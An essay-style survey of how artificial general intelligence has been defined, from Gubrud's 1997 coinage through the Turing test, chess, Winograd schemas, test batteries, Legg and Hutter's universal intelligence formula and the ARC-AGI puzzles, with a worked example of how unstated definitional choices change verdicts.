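# Defining Artificial General Intelligence by a Fixed Set of Human Cognitive Abilities

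## What it means to fix the definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level ability, one that can do most of the mental work people do rather than a single job such as playing chess or filtering spam. Most people who use the term would roughly accept that definition, but they disagree about how broad and how strong the ability has to be, and whose abilities it should be compared with. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

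One proposed remedy is to list cognitive abilities, taken from the study of human minds, and call a system AGI when it matches people on all of them. The best-known version, which Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, lists ten. Proponents hope that a list written in advance won't change as machines improve. But the other parts of the definition can change even if the list stays the same.

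The wording of the definition matters because people base decisions on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same. These forecasts are old by the standards of the field, but the 69-year gap came from the wording of the question. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a clause about AGI in their partnership agreement until they dropped it in April 2026, according to The Decoder. Some government policies mention AGI too, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American in 2024 that a regulation to fit every definition of it is "simply impossible" (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*).

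In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that automated factories and armies would destabilize relations between great powers. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a person in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations". They had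 to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, quotes this definition almost thirty years later but leaves out the words "industrial or military". This small omission turns a definition about industry and the military into one about minds in general.

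Gubrud's use of the phrase did not catch on, and the people who later made it popular had never seen his use of it. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and is now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled feeling that the term lacked "pizazz", but nobody had offered anything better.

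People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor called *g*. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, counts the link to *g* among the strong points of the term “AGI”, so the idea of measuring machines by the science of human abilities was present in the name from early on. He also admits that “general” is a problem, because no real system is good at everything.

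The term spread among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it implied that everybody else's work was trivial.

Ordinary use of the term AGI also fails to distinguish how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models were clumsy but could attempt almost any task put into words, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, considered them AGI already for that reason. Other people now use AGI to mean something far beyond any human.

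### A thing and the test that stands for it

An operational definition specifies a procedure and the result that decides whether the term applies. The idea goes back to a practical problem faced by the physicist Percy Bridgman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, and he had to work out what a claim about pressure could mean at those pressures. His favorite example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman held that two procedures strictly give two concepts, which can share a name only if the procedures' results agree wherever both can be used.

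Psychologists eagerly adopted the idea. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. That time is easy to measure and is a decent proxy for hunger, but it isn't the same thing, because a sick rat may go a day without food and still not be hungry.

In 1927 Bridgman wrote that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. If that were right, a test of hunger or intelligence would be correct by definition, and nobody could sensibly ask whether it was a good test. Bridgman later conceded that the statement went too far. Later psychologists settled on a weaker view. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, they used an operational definition to specify, partially and provisionally, what they would count as evidence of what they were studying.

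Only the weaker view makes sense for AGI. People can use a list of abilities with tests to settle whether a system qualifies, which they can't do with the phrase "human-level". But a system could pass the tests and still lack what people had in mind when they wrote the list. Someone who says "it passed, but it isn't really intelligent" may be making excuses or may have noticed this gap, and you can't tell which from the test result alone.

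### The six parts of a definition

"Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" sounds like something one could test. But Aguilera Briones points out that it leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Written out in full, a definition based on abilities has six parts:

1. the list of domains, meaning the broad classes of ability it covers, such as reasoning or long-term memory
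2. the tasks that measure each domain
3. the group of people with whom the system is compared
4. the pass mark, for example the score of the middle person in that group
5. the rule for combining results, which says whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another
6. the test conditions, such as the tools, the time and the memory that the system may use

Most proposals fix some of these and leave the rest open. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition compares machines with workers, but doesn't specify the occupations, the standard, the cost or the amount of supervision. "Levels of AGI", published by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023, sets out a fixed scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". It leaves open which tasks to test, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one,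 and how to measure human skill.

The newer framework from the same company specifies more details. Burnell and colleagues name ten faculties and set rules for choosing tasks, such as keeping them private so that no system can have seen the answers. They compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and give both the same instructions and tools. They describe what a system above the median person on all ten faculties would look like, and one at the 99th percentile, but they don't declare either to be AGI. They also leave open how to combine the results of several tasks into one score for a faculty.

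Test conditions can decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a system has to work out the goal for itself. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. This leaves open which score should count as the model's. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they grant that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

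### One system, two verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on parts of the definition that people tend to leave unstated. Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 on reasoning, 90 on knowledge and 55 on remembering things for several days. The definition sets the pass mark in each domain at the median score of adults who finished secondary school, and requires a pass in all three. The medians are 70, 65 and 60, so the system falls five points short on memory and is not AGI.

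Now change one part at a time and leave the system alone.

| What changes | Reasoning needed (system has 80) | Knowledge needed (system has 90) | Memory needed (system has 55) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 65 | 60 | Not AGI |
| Pass mark: 25th percentile of the group instead of the median | 55 | 50 | 45 | AGI |
| Comparison group: all adults instead of those who finished secondary school | 62 | 55 | 52 | AGI |
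| Combining rule: the average counts, not each domain | 70 | 65 | 60 | AGI (average of 75 against 65) |

Each of these changes is defensible. "Human" more naturally refers to all adults than to people with a school certificate, and most exams average scores. But averaging treats points in different domains as interchangeable, so the 25 spare points in knowledge more than offset the five missing in memory. The memory score could drop to 25, far below the human median, without changing the averaged verdict. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. If it is meant to determine whether a machine could take over a person's job, forgetting nearly everything within days is a serious problem, however broad the machine's knowledge.

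The same thing happens with real systems. Aguilera Briones examined the common argument that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the conclusion could follow if beating that adult on a broad enough selection of tasks is sufficient, but it failed if the system had to match the same adult across the whole range of abilities, because its long-term memory was so weak. He did the scoring alone, and the systems he considered are no longer current, so I would not rely on the particular verdicts.

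 The dependence on an unstated rule doesn't go away with newer systems.

### When a definition changes

People tend to call any change that goes against the machines "moving the goalposts". The phrase lumps together changes that deserve quite different responses.

People sometimes raise the standard for intelligence simply because a machine has met it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once a machine can do something that seemed uniquely human, we habitually demote that ability to a mechanical skill. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which had served as a proxy for thinking but suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue won.

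In other cases people replace a test because it has proved a poor measure of the ability it was meant to test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam because a person who scores well can probably do many other things that lawyers do, while a machine with the same score may not be able to. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests seeing revisions to AI tests in general this way, as a sign that we better understand what intelligence is.

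Sometimes people correct an error. Suppose someone had miscopied the memory median into the table as 60 when the true figure was 50. The system would then pass under the original definition, without anyone having changed their mind about what AGI means.

Errors are usually easy to recognize, but it is harder to tell whether someone has raised the standard for AGI or replaced a test, because the same decision can be described either way. Deep Blue could only play chess, which is a good reason to stop treating chess as a measure of general intelligence, but many people found that reason only after Kasparov had lost.

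In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to judge whether a revised test is legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centered universe kept adding circles to their model to fit each new observation, and predicted nothing new. On this view, a revised test is legitimate if it comes with a positive account of what was missing and a new task that a machine could pass, not just the objection "that isn't real intelligence." The essay's example is the ARC-AGI series, in which each version targets abilities that the previous one did not.

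This helps, but an inventive enough critic could keep producing well-motivated tests forever, so that no system would ever qualify as AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore also asks for a threshold stated beforehand, a record of changes, and revisions that apply only to results not yet known. He finds that the move from the first ARC-AGI to the second was open and publicly justified, but that scores on the two versions cannot be compared directly.

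The kind of change also determines what should happen to earlier verdicts. If the change corrects an error, they should be recalculated. If it replaces a poor test, the old scores are still accurate for that test, but they no longer support the conclusion people drew from them. If people raised the threshold only because a machine had met it, the old verdict was right under the rule everyone had accepted, and there is no good reason to withdraw it.

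## Single tests proposed, passed and set aside since 1950

To judge whether a machine was intelligent, people long looked for one task that only an intelligent thing could do. Machines have since done several of these tasks, and researchers have usually then decided that the task was a poor criterion. This pattern is the main evidence for the charge that critics of AI keep changing the criteria after machines meet them.

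### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it by defining the words. He wrote that if ordinary usage fixed their meaning, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, the man tries to pass for the woman, and an interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

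Turing argued that if nobody could tell a machine from a person, we would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), John McCarthy and Claude Shannon called the test a "strong criterion" in 1956. Marvin Minsky, who had helped them define the problem of AI in 1955, said in 2013 that the test was "a joke, sort of". No machine was close to passing at the time, so he wasn't reacting to a machine's success.

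In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the first clear pass, from experiments whose first results came out in 2025. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A machine's win rate is how often interrogators chose it over the real person, so random guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

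Jones and Bergen gave every language model a short prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

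| Machine | Win rate, students, 5 minutes | Win rate, online workers, 5 minutes | Win rate, online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
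| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona, more than the real people it competed against, but only 36% without it. Instructions about slang and shyness don't make a model better at reasoning, so the difference probably came from style. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they judged a witness by how directly it handled questions, or when they took a witness for human because it didn't know something.

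Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. They deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone, since a model had to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that the models are very good at imitating people in short conversations.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment in Finland. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to rule out that the judges were moderately better than chance.

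Some critics accepted the results but dismissed the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, that language models "pretty arguably, do pass". He added that they exploit the same weakness ELIZA did, people's readiness to see a mind in a program that talks. But a contributor to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, would not call the result a pass until a model had succeeded under stricter conditions.

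By then few researchers were using the test anyway. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, summarizes an article in Science that says the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, the only evidence it cited for the Turing test came from earlier GPT models.

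### Chess

Chess was a useful test because nobody could dispute the result. In 1957 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might reply that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

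In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov went on to win the match. He wrote in Time (*The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*) that a pawn sacrifice in the first game had given him his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". He lost the six-game rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5 (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*).

Deep Blue could produce extraordinarily good chess moves, but nothing else. It could not talk about poetry or even about chess. Davis points out that it had no way to answer "What is checkmate?" or to say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

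Experts quoted in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 match printed in The Spokesman-Review, disagreed about what this showed. Simon said "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program discarded useless moves instead of examining every possibility. Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

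After the rematch, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was not really intelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular complaint that it merely searched through moves "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron is as blind as a chess program. A future machine could overcome the objection about narrowness by doing more things, but the objection about blind search would apply to any machine and to the human brain.

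### Pronouns and common sense

Organizers of Turing test contests had meanwhile given prizes to chatbots that plainly weren't intelligent. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the test with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he thought would be easier to mark and harder to cheat. In a typical item, the test-taker reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and must say which of the two is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a crude rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" works exactly half the time. People get about 95% right, apparently by using common sense about objects and containers, and Levesque expected machines to need it too.

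The only formal competition took place in 2016, and the best of its six systems scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. By November 2019 a system based on a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 items.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that the challenge had been easy to mark but had failed as a test of common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create it, so they had reason to defend it. They note that word associations alone could solve 37 of the 273 items. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs and not trees. When other researchers corrected for loose marking, leftover clues and answers leaking in from the training text, the models' scores dropped significantly.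 This evidence all comes from models from 2022 or earlier, which passed the test and still made basic mistakes about everyday objects. Later models may well have more common sense, but that would not fix the test's faults.

Critics had also predicted the outcome long before any system came close. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that a prize would lead engineers to find "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of problem. Ed Hovy, a computer scientist, thought a smart graduate student could probably beat the test. The first system to do much better than chance came from a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, who later became the lead author of the paper on the test's defeat.

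### Making coffee and holding a job

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed what came to be called the employment test. He wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He wanted systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, the way they teach each other, rather than a separate program for each job.

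People still do most paid work, so no system has passed the employment test in practice, but "could be automated" is a weaker condition and much harder to check. As evidence on office work, the AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-6 Astra of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't measure whether it could learn to be a nurse or a plumber. As worded, the test also changes over time unless someone fixes the list of jobs at a particular date. When a machine takes over a task completely, people stop doing it for pay, and it drops out of the set of tasks to automate.

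The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The unfamiliar home makes the test difficult because the machine can't learn the kitchen in advance. A language model cannot attempt the test without a robot body. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

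The coffee test lost influence even though no machine had passed it. In 1970, Minsky's list of what a generally intelligent machine would do included greasing a car and having a fight. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is an easier standard for machines to meet, and hardly anyone objected to the change.

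### The AI effect

In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that once AI researchers solve a problem, other fields absorb the solution and people stop calling it AI, so the researchers are always left with the failures. This happened to software that reads printed text. People now call this pattern the AI effect.

Its best-known formulation is a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, which Hofstadter printed in 1979 as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says in his *CV* that his actual words, from around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquoted version is about a field losing credit for its successes, which McCorduck also described. Tesler meant that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit Hofstadter also described. He thought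 people do this because they define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and he said they treat animals the same way.

Tesler's version is an accusation of bad faith, but the evidence for it often has an innocent explanation. Most one-task tests rely on the following argument, where X is chess or any other task:

1. Only a generally intelligent thing could do X.
2. This machine does X.
3. So this machine is generally intelligent.

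If the first two statements are true, the third must be true as well. Deep Blue beat the world champion but wasn't generally intelligent, since it could only play chess. So the first statement was false. Before 1997 a person could sincerely believe that only a general intelligence could play chess that well, because every strong player anyone had met was a human who could also hold a conversation. Hofstadter had published this belief, and he could honestly give it up once Deep Blue refuted it.

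The reply works only if people have separate evidence that the machine lacks general intelligence. For Deep Blue, the evidence was everything it couldn't do. Someone whose only evidence is that it's a machine has assumed the conclusion, and could use the same reply to dismiss any test.

The Turing test is a harder case because GPT-4.5 is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. It can chat, write programs and explain tax law. The result depended heavily on a persona, and there is an old worry that people are easily fooled. Together these are the best reason to stop relying on the test, and a good one. But anyone who sincerely accepted Turing's criterion before 2025 should admit that a machine has now met it.

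In other cases people have demanded a harder test without giving a reason. After the first game in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. He didn't say what chess had failed to measure or why go would do better. A machine later mastered go too, and Kocijan and colleagues list both games among the problems whose solution changed AI in general very little. People who complained about blind search did give a reason, but it ruled out every possible machine. Searle's case is different because he had argued against mechanical thought before the match and had never accepted chess as a test. Outright bad faith is hard to document, since a person who quietly stops caring about chess leaves no argument to examine.

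### Why a list of abilities is harder to fool

A definition based on many abilities avoids the most obvious problem with single tests, which is that a narrow program can pass them. Deep Blue would fail tests of almost all of those abilities, and so would a program that could only resolve pronouns.

How well the list guards against false passes depends on what causes them. Suppose that a system without a given ability still has a 30% chance of passing the test for it. If the causes are unrelated from one test to the next, a system with none of the ten abilities has about a six in a million chance of passing all ten tests (0.3^10). But if there is a common cause, such as all ten tests having leaked into the training data, the chance could stay close to 30%. An engineer could also pass every test by bundling ten narrow programs together, and the bundle might still fail at a task that needed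 two of the abilities at once.

The coffee test illustrates a risk in choosing the list of abilities. If people leave out abilities because machines are bad at them, a system can match humans on everything listed and still be unable to do much of what people do.

In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the creators of the Winograd challenge whether they would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. Anyone proposing a longer list of tests could ask the same about each test, and about the whole list, before any system passes. If the answer is no, they can revise the test then, when nobody can accuse them of doing it to stop a machine from qualifying.

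## Batteries, formulas and levels from 2003 to 2024

If no single task can show that a machine is generally intelligent, an obvious alternative is to give it many. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, suggested this in 1973. He complained that psychologists studied small pieces of the mind separately and that nobody put the pieces together. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that could take a whole intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which includes subtests on general knowledge, arithmetic and arranging blocks.

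Hardly anyone tried this for thirty years. When researchers came back to the problem, some wrote lists of tests, as Newell had wanted. Others instead defined intelligence by a formula, by how efficiently a system learns, or by the paid work it can do.

### Batteries that nobody adopted

Newell's idea came back under the name "psychometric AI", after psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) first defined intelligence as doing very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. They then widened this to tests of any mental ability, including mechanical skill and creativity (such as listing unusual uses for tin cans), but asked only for "at least solid performance".

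They also built a robot, PERI, to work through the WAIS one subtest at a time. It had an arm, a camera and a program that reasoned by logic, and it could solve any puzzle that involved arranging blocks to match a pattern. It solved a harder block puzzle, sold as a toy, in a few seconds, while a clever person might need half an hour. This was good engineering, but a program written for one subtest is still narrow. Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted PERI to pass tests it had never seen, which would have answered this objection, but they were a long way from achieving it. "All established tests" also isn't a fixed list, since psychologists keep publishing new ones. In *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), Bringsjord conceded that the approach was "not all that prominent in AI".

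Ordinary IQ tests were also too easy to exploit. In their 2008 conference paper *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy pointed to a program of only 960 lines that, according to its creators, got average human scores on several of these tests. It scored points on arithmetic, logic and pattern questions without understanding language.

Also in 2003, the cognitive scientists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned another of Newell's ideas into a list of twelve criteria they called the Newell test. To meet them, a mind has to behave flexibly, work in real time, act in ways that serve its needs, use a vast amount of knowledge, cope with the unexpected, combine different kinds of knowledge, use language, have a sense of self and learn from its surroundings. It also has to develop as a child does, be something that could have evolved, and be able to run on a brain.

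The last three criteria make little sense as demands on a machine, because Anderson and Lebiere were grading theories of the human mind. They graded two, including their own, from "worst" to "best". Theirs got the top grade for real-time behavior but poor grades for language and fit with the brain, and both theories got the lowest grade for evolution. They had no good way to decide the grade for some criteria. Agassi (2004), in *Newell's list*, praised the test for being explicit, unlike Turing's, but thought its picture of cognition was incomplete. Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test rewards a theory for covering many areas when it should penalize false predictions.

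The closest thing to an actual exam for machines came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its program on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) paid for the design of a "cognitive decathlon", which the psychologist Shane Mueller described in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* in 2008. It had about twenty tasks in six groups, which the machine would have to do with a real or simulated robot body.

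| Group | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Vision | Decide whether two objects are the same when they face different ways |
| Search | Find a hidden light without checking the same place again and again |
| Manual control and learning | Copy an instructor who picks up or assembles objects |
| Knowledge | Say whether a particular arrangement of objects has appeared in this room before |
| Language and concepts | Learn from examples what a new noun, adjective or verb refers to |
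| Simple motor control | Follow a moving object smoothly with the eyes |

The decathlon's standard for comparison was a typical two-year-old. At first a machine would only have to succeed at the tasks, but later it would also have to show the same broad patterns of performance as people. For example, when people plan a route through several points, their routes are typically only about 5% longer than the shortest one, and their planning time grows in proportion to the number of points. A machine that found the shortest route by brute force would solve the problem but would not match this pattern.

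DARPA canceled the program after the design phase, and no machine ever took the decathlon. *The Cognitive Decathlon* (Mueller, 2010) offers only a version of many of the tests in software for psychology experiments.

Simpson and Twardy had meanwhile compared the decathlon with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities based on correlations between test scores. They found that the decathlon covered vision and memory well, but wanted to add tests of reasoning about new problems, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, and speed. They also repeated the advice from CHC theory to measure each broad ability with at least two different tests, so that the result doesn't depend on a single narrow skill. The idea of judging machines by a list of abilities from CHC theory was therefore in print seventeen years before Hendrycks and his co-authors based their definition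 on the theory.

In 2012, Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and ten co-authors published a roadmap to human-level AGI in AI Magazine. They listed fourteen areas of competence, including perception, memory, emotion and building things, and seven scenarios for testing them, including a preschool, unfamiliar video games and Wozniak's coffee test. The roadmap was a plan for creating tests and had no ready-to-use tasks or pass marks.

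Lack of money and unfinished tests explain part of this record, but there were also no suitable systems to test. A programmer could write special software for almost any single item, whereas a general system would first have to understand the task. Simpson and Twardy remarked that understanding the instructions might be harder than taking the test. Language models later removed much of that obstacle, which is one reason batteries became practical again in the 2020s.

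### A formula without people in it

All these lists start from human abilities. Shane Legg, who had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, tried with his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter to do without them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled dozens of informal definitions down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that could apply to a person, a dog or a chatbot and that rested on principles unlikely to change over time. They wrote it as a formula:

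Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
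- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula adds up the agent's performance across all environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so some have to count for less than others. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be tried first. IQ tests rely on the same rule. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 next. We count 10 as the intelligent answer only because the rule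 behind it is simpler.

To illustrate the weights, suppose there are just three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the last is chess. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A chess computer that gets the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A crude learner that gets half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing at chess scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards.

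Nobody can calculate the exact score, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. If you find a program of 500 bits that describes the environment, you know that K is at most 500. To show that no shorter program would do, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of them never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. So you can improve your estimate of K, but you can't in general know when you have reached the true value. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version for real programs. Each substitute changes the definition and involves new choices.

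The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But a ten-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of language can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. For example, Deep Blue could receive a very high intelligence score in a language with a one-letter command for chess. Insisting on the simplest possible language would limit this effect, but someone would still have to choose how to measure simplicity.

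*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with more than 100 bits of complexity hardly affect the formula's result, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a kitchen or a law firm surely involves more than 100 bits of complexity, so the formula gives almost no weight to most of what people would want an AGI to do.

Once someone has chosen the language, the formula is about as fixed as a definition can be. It already includes every task, so no one will need to add one when a new machine appears. But the formula does not set the score a system needs to count as an AGI. Setting that threshold at the human level would require a score for humans, which nobody can calculate either.

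### Tests that change on purpose

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the AI field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because engineers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A high score then reflects the effort that went in more than the system's ability to handle anything new. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how much new skill a system gains from limited experience, given what it already knew and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If one person plays good chess after fifty games and another needs five thousand to reach the same level, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

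This also explains the AI effect better than most critics have. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a machine can play well without using one. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task consists of learning many different new skills, and on this view the intelligence behind Deep Blue was that of its engineers.

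He designed a test to match, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and require only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count a few objects.

Machines did badly for several years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 the organizers reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. By 2026 the best models had nearly saturated the test, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

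ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the same kind of puzzle, came out in March 2025. Chollet and colleagues reported that May that o3 scored 3% on it. Aguilera Briones notes that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited the hardware programs could use, scored 24%. The organizers have since moved on to the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

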